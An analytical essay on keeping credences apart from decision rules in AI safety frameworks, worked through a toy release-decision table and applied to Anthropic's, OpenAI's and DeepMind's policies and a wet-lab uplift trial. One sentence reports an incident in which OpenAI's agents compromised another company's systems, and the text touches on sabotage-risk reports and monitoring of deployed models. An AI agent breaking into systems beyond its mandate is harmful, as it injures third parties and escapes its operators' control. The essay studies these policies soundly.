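# Separating Beliefs from Decision Rules in Safety Frameworks under Deep Uncertainty

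## Beliefs, decision rules and deep uncertainty

A safety framework is a published policy that sets out how an organisation will assess severe risks and what it will do about them. Its writers have to judge how likely a harm is, which depends on evidence, and decide what to do about it, which also depends on how bad the harm would be and how much must be given up to prevent it. They often combine the two in a single threshold, such as "if a model can do X, apply safeguard Y". Readers then can't tell whether the writers chose the threshold because they thought the harm was likely or because they thought it would be severe even if unlikely.

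The problem arises in at least three places. AI companies publish scaling policies, which set out stronger safeguards for more capable models. Welfare precautions protect animals, AI systems and other beings that may be sentient (able to have experiences that feel good or bad) before anyone has established that they are. Risk limits are numerical caps, such as a maximum yearly probability of a disaster, above which a regulator or company will not accept an activity.

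A hypothetical case helps separate beliefs from decision rules. A company has trained an AI model and does not know whether it is safe or dangerous. It can release the model without special safeguards, release it with them, or delay. The table gives the value of each outcome.

| | Model is safe | Model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Unguarded release | 10 | −1000 |
| Guarded release | 7 | −100 |
| Delay | 0 | 0 |

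Safeguards cause a loss of 3 if the model is safe, for example because they block some legitimate users. If the model is dangerous, they prevent nine tenths of the harm.

### Credence and evidence

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Let *p* be the company's credence that the model is dangerous. Most Bayesians, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, accept two core norms for credences. At any one time, credences in a set of exclusive possibilities that covers every case must be non-negative and sum to 1. When new evidence comes in, a person should drop every possibility that the evidence excludes to zero and scale up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1 again. For a danger *D* and evidence *E* this procedure gives Bayes' rule:

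P(D | E) = P(E | D) × P(D) / P(E)

Suppose the company starts with a credence of 0.1% that its model is dangerous, and has a test that flags 90% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones. Before the test there are four possibilities: dangerous and flagged (0.09%), dangerous and missed (0.01%), safe but flagged (4.995%), and safe and cleared (94.905%). If the test flags the model, the two possibilities without a flag drop to zero. The other two add up to 5.085%, so the credence that the model is dangerous becomes 0.09/5.085, or about 1.8%. This is almost eighteen times the starting credence, but the model is still very probably safe.

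This calculation does not use the payoffs. If the starting credence and the test's error rates are the same, the credence after the flag should be 1.8% whether the danger is a rude chatbot or an epidemic.

### Utility and the break-even point

The payoffs are utilities, numbers that represent how strongly someone prefers one outcome to another. The usual way to set them uses gambles, an approach that goes back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, and who is indifferent between a certain holiday in Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok's utility is then three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. Likewise, the 7 in the table means that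 the company is indifferent between having a safe, guarded model for certain and taking a gamble with a 99.7% chance of the best result and a 0.3% chance of the worst.

The zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so only the relative sizes of the differences between outcomes are meaningful. Comparing one person's utilities with another's requires further assumptions. The table depends on such a comparison, because most of the 10 may go to the company and its customers while most of the −1000 falls on strangers. Whoever fills it in has therefore already judged how much the strangers' interests count relative to those of the company and its customers.

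A decision rule takes beliefs and values as inputs and says which options may be chosen. The orthodox rule is to choose the option with the greatest expected utility: multiply the utility of each result by its probability and add up. For an act *f* and possible states of the world *s*, the formula is

U(f) = Σ u(f(s)) × P(s)

In the release case this gives:

- Unguarded release: 10(1 − p) − 1000p = 10 − 1010p
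- Guarded release: 7(1 − p) − 100p = 7 − 107p
- Delay: 0

Guarding beats not guarding when 7 − 107p is greater than 10 − 1010p, hence when 903p is greater than 3. The break-even point is p = 3/903, about 0.33%. (Delay becomes the best option only above 7/107, about 6.5%.)

So a company that is 99.5% sure its model is safe should still guard it, because the remaining 0.5% chance of danger is above the break-even point of 3/903, about 0.33%. The 3 is the loss from using safeguards if the model is safe, and the 903 is that 3 plus the 900 that safeguards save if it is dangerous. Neither number depends on how likely the model is to be dangerous. If both harms were ten times worse, at −10,000 and −1000, the break-even point would drop to 3/9003, about 0.03%, even though nobody had learned anything new about the model. A low trigger therefore reflects the stakes, though critics and defenders of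 a cautious policy may both mistake it for a forecast that the model is dangerous.

### How Savage keeps belief and value apart

The statistician Leonard Savage made the separation between *P* and *u* in the formula most explicit. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972), first published in 1954, describes a decision in terms of states of the world, which the person is uncertain about; consequences, which the person cares about; and acts, which assign a consequence to each state. In his example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and holds a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. The egg being rotten is one state, and a six-egg omelet with a saucer to wash is one consequence. The cook has beliefs about the states and desires about the consequences, and combines them only when comparing the acts.

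One of Savage's postulates separates judgments of probability from the size of the stakes. If a person would rather bet on the brown egg being good than on the white one when the prize is a dollar, they should have the same preference when the prize is a penny, because the size of the prize has no bearing on which egg is more likely to be good. Under the same postulate, an evaluator in the release case may not raise *p* on the grounds that the harm would be enormous. The table already includes the harm, so raising *p* would count it twice.

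Savage, however, derived beliefs and values from preferences among acts. He proved that if these preferences satisfy his axioms, exactly one probability function, together with a utility function, represents them as maximising expected utility. This requires the person to have preferences over every possible assignment of consequences to states, including acts that nobody could perform, such as one that results in a wet walk whether or not it rains. A real company makes only a handful of choices. An outsider who sees it guard a model can infer that *p* is above 0.33% only by already knowing the payoffs. Otherwise, a fairly likely nuisance and a very unlikely catastrophe explain the choice equally well. The theory separates beliefs from values, but an observer cannot recover that separation from conduct alone, so the company has to write it down.

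The decision rule is distinct from both of its inputs. Maurice Allais published a puzzle in 1953 that illustrates this. In one version, someone draws one of 100 tickets. Many people prefer a certain $2400 to a lottery that pays $2500 on 33 tickets, $2400 on 66 and nothing on one. Yet when the 66 tickets pay nothing under either option, many of the same people switch and prefer $2500 on 33 tickets to $2400 on 34. No assignment of utilities to the prizes makes both choices maximise expected utility. Everyone agrees on the probabilities, so the dispute is about whether a good rule may give extra weight to certainty, not about belief.

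### Triggers as decisions made in advance

A trigger is a condition fixed in advance that requires a stated action once it is judged to be met. Savage's theory allows triggers because he treated the choice of a whole plan as one decision. The cook's real options include "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast". Similarly, before running its test, the company can adopt a plan to guard the model if the test flags it and otherwise release it unguarded. At the starting credence of 0.1%, this plan has an expected utility of about 9.65, compared with 8.99 for never guarding and 6.89 for always guarding (ignoring the cost of the test).

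But the condition in a plan of this sort is a test result, so people can apply the plan without ever mentioning *p*. The starting credence, the error rates and the payoffs all went into the choice of trigger, but they can't be seen in it. Suppose the company later discovers that its test flags half of all safe models instead of one in twenty. A flag now raises the credence only to about 0.18%, which is below the break-even point. The published rule still requires safeguards that the company's values no longer support, and someone who has only the rule cannot work this out.

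Savage also saw a limit to planning. Taken to the extreme, his "look before you leap" principle would require a person to choose one policy for an entire life in advance, which he called "utterly ridiculous". In practice, people isolate a small world and plan within it, but he had no general criteria for selecting that world. Sorting models into "safe" and "dangerous" is an example of using a very small world.

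### When there is no single probability

So far *p* has been one number. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Knight (1921) used "risk" for cases where people know the distribution of outcomes in a group of instances, either by calculation or from past statistics. He used "uncertainty" for cases where the situation is too nearly unique for people to form such a group. Fire insurance deals with risk, but the first release of a new kind of AI model looks much more like uncertainty. People who cite the distinction tend to leave out Knight's concession that it doesn't affect conduct when only a single isolated case is at issue. He thought that the person then turns an opinion into a fraction and feels about it as they would about any other probability.

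The current term is deep uncertainty, which analysts trace to Lempert, Popper and Bankes's 2003 work on long-term policy, *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines it as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know or cannot agree on the right model of a system, the probabilities of its key variables, or how to value the outcomes. Models and probabilities are beliefs, but the values placed on outcomes are not. Two people may be in deep uncertainty about a release because they disagree about *p*, or because one would write −1000 in the table where the other would write −50,000. More testing would help only with the disagreement about *p*.

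When the difficulty is in assigning probabilities, one response is to replace the single credence with a credal set, which contains every probability the evidence leaves open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) likens it to a committee whose members each hold one precise opinion. If an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion, the probability of drawing red is 1/3, but the probability of drawing blue could be anything from 0 to 2/3.

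Scholars disagree about whether a rational person may settle on a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Savage's axioms require a person to rank every pair of acts; he considered relaxing this requirement but conjectured that doing so would prove "a blind alley". Mark Kaplan argued in the 1980s that someone who ranks everything assigns a definite probability to every hypothesis, even when the evidence is too thin to justify one. Isaac Levi, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, held that a definite number can be "unwarranted and arbitrary" even for someone whose mind is perfectly clear. Kaplan and Levi seem to be right, at least about new technologies, because Bayes' rule specifies how to update a starting credence, but the two core norms leave the choice of that credence open.

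In the release case, the starting probability can change the decision. Suppose one evaluator starts at 1 in 1000 and another at 1 in 100,000, and both see the same flag from the original test. The first arrives at 1.8% and should guard the release, while the second arrives at 0.018% and should not. If the evaluators cannot tell from the evidence which starting probability is right, the range includes the break-even point, and expected utility does not determine a choice without a further rule, such as using the least favourable probability in the range. If the range instead ran from 1% to 5%, guarded release would be best at every point in it, so the choice would not depend on the exact figure.

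### From threat to measure

A safety framework can be described as a chain of five links. The first is a threat, meaning a way severe harm could come about. The second is a test that bears on that threat. Someone uses the results to form an estimate, which may be a credence, a range or only a phrase such as "unlikely". A trigger converts the estimate into a requirement, and a measure is what the organisation must do to meet it. The test and estimate are mainly matters of belief. The choice of threat and measure depends on values as well as beliefs, and the trigger contains the decision rule, which reflects the stakes.

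Regulators have long drawn a similar line. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes ordinary risk management as two phases: a risk assessment, which should be as free of values as possible, and then a choice among responses in the light of the interests of those affected. (Precautionary principles, which call for action before science has established a harm, have versions that work in either phase.)

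Actual frameworks separate beliefs from decision rules less neatly. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the original Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) of the AI company Anthropic, which tied levels of capability to required safeguards and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Under the second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the existing capability thresholds, or if they had passed a threshold and the stronger safeguards were ready. Testers can assess how far a model is from a threshold, but what counts as sufficient depends on what happens if they are wrong, and therefore on a value like the −1000 in the table. A tester who signs off on "sufficiently far away" has made a value judgement along with a measurement. Anthropic replaced this version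 in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the edition in force from July, gives a central place to published Risk Reports.

Mixing beliefs with decision rules is not always a mistake. Toxicologists commonly set an acceptable human dose by dividing the dose found acceptable in animals by 100. This factor allows for uncertainty about how animal results apply to humans and also adds a margin of safety. It is crude, but a regulator can apply it the same day to a substance about which almost nothing is known, without having to believe that humans are 100 times more sensitive than rats.

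An organisation may be unable to keep its beliefs about a danger separate from its rule for acting on them, because the choice of tests and the wording of estimates already depend on judgements about what matters. Even if it can, it is unclear whether it should. Stating *p* and the payoffs separately would let outsiders see which of the two they object to, but it would also give a company under commercial pressure two numbers to adjust, whereas with a bare rule it could only break the rule.

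## Acting because a danger cannot be ruled out

If a company adds safeguards only once it has proof that a model is dangerous, a test too weak to detect the danger will leave the model unguarded. A rule-out standard instead requires the company to act unless the evidence shows that the danger is absent. Anthropic wrote such a standard into its RSP in 2024, and OpenAI has since classified models on the same basis. Under this standard, people who disagree about how likely a danger is can still agree on a precaution, but they also have to agree on what evidence would show that the danger is absent. The published rules set no numerical threshold for that.

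### The burden of proof in Anthropic's policy

The first RSP, published in September 2023, grouped its required safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASL), with ASL-2 for the models of the time and ASL-3 for more capable ones. Anthropic (2026) explains in its announcement of the policy's third version that it left ASL-4 and beyond largely undefined on purpose, because it could not yet specify safeguards for models several generations away.

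Tests take place at intervals, and a model can improve between them. Under the first version of the policy, tests were therefore supposed to flag a model while it was still a factor of six short of danger in "effective compute", which combines training compute with improvements in algorithms. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) concedes that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this margin, and that it could not confidently predict the margin with its methods. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

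The second version, in force from October 2024 until February 2026, put the burden of proof on the company. After a full round of testing, Anthropic had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a capability threshold, barring surprising advances in the techniques that outsiders can use to improve a finished model. The showing had four parts:

- a convincing map of the most likely and most consequential threats, with no substantial threat left out
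- tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills
- attempts by researchers, with resources comparable to a realistic attacker's, to get useful help from a version of the model without its safety training
- an informal forecast of how far results would improve before the next round

If the company could not show this, it would "act as though the model has surpassed" the threshold. It would add the stronger safeguards and check that the level above was unnecessary. The company warned in a footnote that there might be a long period when models were not demonstrably close to a threshold but it still could not rule out the risk to its satisfaction.

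These rules specified which way doubt should count but not how much doubt was enough. In the release case from the previous section, a model with a 5% chance of being dangerous needs safeguards and a model with a 0.1% chance does not, though most people would call the danger "unlikely" in both cases. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the evidence for ruling out the danger was good enough, but the policy did not require them to state what probability they had in mind.

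### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025. A model would reach the relevant threshold, CBRN-3, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Anthropic had judged its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to be far enough below this threshold, although the model had improved on tasks that stand in for steps in making a biological weapon. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company then decided to prepare ASL-3 safeguards for its next most advanced model, even if it had not yet found that they were necessary.

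That model, Claude Opus 4, did clearly better than its predecessor on the stand-in tasks, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside experts who probed it for dangerous behaviour reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. The system card, Anthropic's published account of the model's testing, also described a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with only the internet averaged 25%, and those who also had Opus 4 averaged 63%.

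Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4, and said it was still evaluating whether the model had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold. On the same evidence, it ruled out the need for ASL-4, whose weapons threshold concerns substantial help to state programmes that already have expert teams. It also left the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, which had improved less, under ASL-2. Anthropic could therefore use this standard to distinguish between models and between levels of danger before anyone had settled the CBRN-3 question.

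In announcing the launch, Anthropic gave mostly practical reasons for not waiting. It wanted to develop and refine the safeguards before it needed them, and determining a model's status takes longer as models approach a threshold. The safeguards were also fairly narrow. Classifiers, AI models that screen the main model's inputs and outputs, blocked a small range of material on biological weapons. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights, the numbers an attacker would have to steal to run it without safeguards. Anthropic expected the classifiers to block some legitimate requests and to add moderately to its computing costs. These points suggest that an unnecessary precaution would do little harm, while a late one would do a lot. They aren't evidence that Opus 4 was dangerous, and they apply equally whether one's credence that it was is 2% or 20%.

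### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets two levels of capability, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

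In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and run code. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* records OpenAI's decision to treat the launch as High in biology and chemistry, which it called precautionary. OpenAI defined High as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this.

A year later, OpenAI did the same at the higher level. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), it announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity for an upcoming model, Astra. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

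This time the doubt lasted only 25 days, until OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that the model did meet the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark of known vulnerabilities, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training. The company therefore built a new test from 20 more recent flaws. In expert-led assessments, Astra also found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. Cybersecurity testers can watch a model carry out an attack on their own machines, but nobody may run the equivalent test with a pandemic virus. This difference probably explains much of why OpenAI could answer its question about Astra while Anthropic's question about Opus 4 stayed open.

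OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) introduced it as the company's first model at the Critical level. The two GPT-6.2 models followed in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both are at Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry.

Google DeepMind sets its alert earlier. The third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, defines critical capability levels at which a model without mitigations could do severe harm. Its "early warning evaluations" have alert thresholds set low enough that a model below them should not reach the critical level before the next round of testing. After an alert, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. When Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for chemical,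 biological, radiological and nuclear risks in August 2025, Google released the model with additional mitigations while continuing to assess it. Anthropic's second policy required a fixed set of safeguards when a danger could not be ruled out, whereas a DeepMind alert leads first to more investigation. DeepMind's approach better separates the estimate of danger from the decision about how to respond, but outsiders cannot tell in advance what that response will be.

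### False alarms and misses

A company that decides under doubt can make two mistakes. It can guard a safe model (a false alarm) or leave a dangerous one unguarded (a miss). In the release case, a false alarm means a loss of 3 and a miss means a loss of 900, so the break-even point of 0.33% corresponds to odds of danger of 3 to 900, or 1 to 300. When this company says "we cannot rule out the danger", it therefore means exactly that its credence in the danger is still above 0.33%.

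An all-clear can bring the company's credence below that threshold only if the test rarely misses dangerous models. Suppose the company starts with a credence of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. To bring the odds down to 1 to 300, a reassuring result must be about 16 times as common among safe models as among dangerous ones. A test that clears 95% of safe models could then miss no more than 6% of dangerous ones. If the testers' best estimate is that their methods would miss a dangerous model one time in five, the company still has its duty after they find nothing, no matter how long they looked.

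The burden a measure imposes matters as much as the uncertainty about the danger. At a credence of 5%, guarded release is much better than unguarded release and also better than delay, which becomes the best option only above 6.5%. The same inability to rule out a danger can therefore justify a classifier without justifying a halt. A rule-out standard suits measures whose burden is small relative to the harm. The ASL-3 safeguards appear to have met this condition, since Anthropic says it could implement them alone and at reasonable cost, but it doubts that this will hold at higher levels. For the strongest standard of security against theft, it cites a RAND report that calls the standard "currently not possible". A company that must adopt an impossible safeguard whenever it cannot rule out a danger has in effect promised to stop, and this was among Anthropic's reasons for rewriting the policy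 in 2026.

False alarms also do some harm to safety. OpenAI warned that its checks on Astra would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity, and blocking a defender leaves a flaw open for an attacker. The monitoring also takes a lot of computing power, which OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts at roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models. However, OpenAI introduced part of this monitoring after a separate incident in which its agents compromised another company's systems. The 3 in the table should include such losses. If the true figure were 30, the break-even point would rise to about 3.2%.

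### Tests that nearly every model passes

For several years, companies could help to rule out the danger of biological weapons by showing that their models did worse than experts on tests of biological knowledge. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The tests had become saturated, meaning that models did so well that the scores no longer distinguished one model from another.

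Bayes' rule shows what the company loses. Suppose the starting credence is again 5%, and a dangerous model passes a knowledge test 95% of the time, where a pass is a worrying sign. The table shows how the credence changes as safe models get better at the test.

| Safe models that pass | Credence after a pass | Credence after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 0.28% |
| 50% | 9.1% | 0.52% |
| 90% | 5.3% | 2.6% |

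In the top row the test is worth running. A fail lowers the credence below the break-even point of 0.33%, so the company can release the model unguarded, and a pass raises it enough to justify a delay. In the bottom row a pass raises the credence only from 5% to about 5.3% (0.05 × 0.95 divided by the total chance of a pass, 0.0475 + 0.855). Even a fail leaves it far above 0.33%, so the company would guard the model whatever the result. Once more than about a fifth of safe models pass, a fail can no longer justify releasing a model unguarded.

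Under a rule-out standard, a saturated test leads to safeguards by default because the company can no longer use it to rule out danger. Almost all of the 5.3% probability of danger was there before the test, so the pass added little to it. A critic who sees only that a model passed a biology test and that the company then added safeguards may mistake the pass for the evidence of danger.

These percentages are also harder to obtain than the error rates of a medical test. A hospital can try its test on patients whose disease it has confirmed by other means. No one has a collection of AI models known to be able to guide a novice to a biological weapon, so no one can measure how often such models pass. The 95% and the 90% are judgements, and competent assessors may disagree about them.

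### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic calls this predicament a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer make a strong argument that the risk from a given model is low. But passing these tests is not enough for a strong argument that the risk is high. To get better evidence, Anthropic supported an extensive wet-lab trial, in which people do real laboratory work, and found those results ambiguous too.

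Anthropic does not name the trial, but it is very probably the one that the research group Active Site published six days earlier. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic helped to found, funded it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group had the internet, and the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous content. Participants in both groups worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that together model the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

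Only 4 of 77 people with AI (5.2%) and 5 of 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. People in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. Yet the AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

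Because so few people succeeded, the trial could easily have overlooked a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of completing the core tasks, and a 36% chance of detecting a doubling. Suppose that a dangerous model is one that triples the odds, and that a harmless one yields no significant result 95% of the time. A dangerous model would then yield no significant result 27% of the time, and the trial's outcome would lower a credence of 5% to about 1.5%. That is a real reduction, and still more than four times the break-even point. (The sum uses only the fact that the result was not significant. The slightly lower completion rate with AI is a little more reassuring than that.)

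So the trial was more informative about the probability of danger than about whether to keep the safeguards. METR, one of whose researchers was a senior author of the trial, reports that several people lowered their risk estimates somewhat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that forecasts of biological risk converged on a notably narrower range after respondents saw the results and each other's forecasts. If an organisation reports only whether it can rule out a danger, its reports cannot show such a change.

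The trial was also slow. It began about a month after the launch of Opus 4, one of the models participants could use, and companies launched four more leading models while it was running. By the time the results came out in February 2026, Anthropic was assessing Opus 4.6. Pre-release tests are faster. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, received access to the model for its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) on 26 October and delivered the final report on 13 November, four days before the launch. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether the quick tests are still meaningful. It adds that this works only where a company can tighten safeguards after release, which excludes models whose weights anyone can download.

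Anthropic also had a threshold outside biology, which was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but said that ruling it out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than the company would like. Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

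Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed one of its thresholds, it could use the evidence to press other companies and governments to act. It now says that its own uncertainty made for a weak case. Under this standard, a company can have excellent reasons to guard a model that it thinks has a 2% chance of being dangerous, but its decision gives a government no reason to think the chance is higher. A government that judges the harms of unnecessary safeguards and missed dangers differently may reasonably do nothing.

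### Whose values decide that the evidence is enough

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953, in "The Scientist *Qua* Scientist Makes Value Judgments", that no one can keep values out of a verdict like "sufficiently far below". Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists must decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept or reject it. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We demand far more confidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the chance of such a mistake inductive risk.

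Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that accepting hypotheses is not the scientist's job. A scientist should report how probable a hypothesis is and let those who must act combine that probability with their own values. His strongest point was that one hypothesis serves many decisions. Whether a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus matters much more if the patients are children than if they are monkeys, so no single standard of acceptance can be right for both. A tester who certifies that an AI model is "not dangerous" likewise applies one standard to a company that wants to sell access to the model, a university that wants to run it under supervision, and a government that wants to plan for the worst. If the tester instead reports a 2% probability that the model is dangerous, each of them can apply its own break-even point.

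Rudner had anticipated this reply. He held that a scientist who reports a probability of 2% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 2%, and so has still made a value judgement about how much evidence is enough to accept it. This answer is not very convincing, since a person can have a degree of belief without first accepting a claim about what that degree is.

Heather Douglas gave a better answer in 2000, in "Inductive Risk and Values in Science", by looking at the steps that come before any probability. In one of her cases, toxicologists had fed dioxin to rats and looked for tumours in slides of their livers. Someone had to classify the slides before anyone could calculate the probability that dioxin causes cancer, and different pathologists later read the same slides differently. Wrongly calling a borderline slide cancerous could lead to excessive regulation, while wrongly calling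 it benign could harm the public.

The wet-lab trial involved the same kind of choice. Among all participants, the AI group's advantage in growing cells had a *P* value of 0.059, which is not significant by the usual standard of 0.05. Among those who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the *P* value was 0.025, which is significant. The 0.05 threshold is meant to limit false positives, which is sensible for a new medicine, but in a safety test it may be worse to miss a real effect. Hong and colleagues reported both figures and so left the choice to their readers, much as Jeffrey would have wanted, though they could not do this for every decision in an eight-week experiment.

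Katie Steele added in 2012 that advisers must usually translate their beliefs into a scale that others can use, such as "low" or "high", and that the translation can err in either direction. "We cannot rule it out" is a coarse translation of this kind because it covers probabilities from 0.4% to near certainty.

Jeffrey's division of labour partly survives these objections. Douglas shows that an estimate will contain some value judgements, but they are smaller than the judgement in a bare verdict, and assessors can disclose many of them. She also insists that values may affect how much evidence we require but may never serve as evidence. A safety framework can easily break this rule without anyone noticing. Suppose that testers read every borderline result as dangerous because a miss would be terrible, and executives then apply a trigger of 0.33% for the same reason. They have counted the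 harm twice, and the policy is more cautious than either group intended. The opposite can happen when testers are under pressure to read borderline results as safe because crossing the trigger would be costly.

### Lifting a precaution

Anthropic said in May 2025 that it might remove the ASL-3 protections from Opus 4 if it concluded that the model had not surpassed the threshold. Its policy was stricter, allowing a model to stay at ASL-2 only if it was sufficiently far below the threshold. A model just short of the threshold could therefore lose protections that the policy would have required in the first place.

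By the calculation above, lifting a precaution takes evidence at least as strong as the evidence that would have made it unnecessary in the first place. A single trial with no significant result would need about a 94% chance of detecting a dangerous effect to lower a credence of 5% to the break-even point. Three independent trials with no significant result, each as sensitive as the one by Hong and colleagues, would together lower that 5% credence to about 0.12%. But trials that share a laboratory, a pool of recruits or a way of teaching people to use AI are not independent, and would lower it by less.

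The break-even point also moves once the safeguards exist. Much of the cost of a classifier lies in building it, and the company cannot recover that cost by switching it off. If keeping the safeguards costs only 1 where introducing them cost 3, they remain worthwhile down to a credence of 1/901, or about 0.11%. Even the three trials would not quite lower the credence that far. A company may therefore be right to keep a precaution on evidence that would not have justified introducing it, and critics who call this inconsistent overlook the sunk cost. The break-even point can also rise if the safeguards turn out to block more legitimate work than expected.

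Experience is a poor guide here because we can't see what would have happened without the safeguards. We should expect a year without an attack if the model is harmless, but also if it is dangerous and the classifiers work. Attempts are more informative than outcomes because monitors can count attempted misuse even when it fails. Anthropic planned to use traffic on its platforms in this way to refine its assumptions about, for example, the number of potential attackers. Such data helps estimate how often someone would exploit a dangerous model, but it doesn't show whether the model could help them.

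A direct demonstration would be the most decisive evidence, but demonstrations can mostly show only that a model has an ability, not that it lacks one. Astra's attack on a hardened browser showed that it had the ability, while a failed attack would have shown only that those testers did not succeed with those tools. Evidence that clears an old model also comes too late to be of much use to a company that releases a stronger model every few months, because it does not clear the new one. METR advises companies to think in advance about which trial results should make safeguards mandatory. Companies could also set conditions in advance for removing safeguards, by specifying the size of effect that a trial must be able to detect and how recent the tested model must be.

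## How a costly trigger distorts the estimate behind it

If a company's framework requires work to stop once its staff judge a model dangerous, whoever makes that judgement also decides whether work stops. People who would lose from a stoppage then have a reason to report slightly less danger than they believe there is. They can do this without lying, by choosing the more reassuring of two defensible tests, reading a borderline result generously, or asking for one more round of evidence before raising the alarm. A safety team that wants a larger budget may instead overstate the danger.

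The release case treated the credence *p* as settled by the evidence before anyone consults the trigger. With a costly trigger, the measure also influences the estimate.

### Pressure to stay below the line

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on its policy, and led the rewrite that took effect in February 2026. In a personal account published with the new version, he described how the old one had affected the people applying it.

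The two thresholds that worried Karnofsky most were CBRN-4, which concerned substantial help to state weapons programmes, and AI R&D-5, which concerned a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Staff generally understood that a model past either threshold would need protection against theft by states. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve this within about two years without pausing development, perhaps for years, or doing something equally drastic. Declaring that a model had crossed either threshold could therefore have badly damaged the company, with little public benefit that he could see. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked these abilities and that safeguards were on track, though he added, "I don't think we have actually made unreasonable calls".

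Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year, and the distortion was one of his arguments for it, so he had some reason to stress it. But it is also awkward for someone in his position to admit. His admission is probably better evidence than his reassurance, because people notice that they are under pressure much more easily than they notice that it has changed their opinion. When the evidence is ambiguous, an estimate can move a long way and still be reasonable.

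His account also allows a comparison between two safety levels at Anthropic. The ASL-3 protections against misuse were demanding but achievable. He says the policy led researchers to prioritise better classifiers and many departments to cooperate, and Anthropic applied the protections to Opus 4 without proof that the model needed them. At the next level, staff could not meet the requirement, so the pressure shifted to the assessment. OpenAI's handling of Astra fits the same pattern. The company declared a doubt that paused some of its own work, but it could meet its stricter conditions and release the model within a month.

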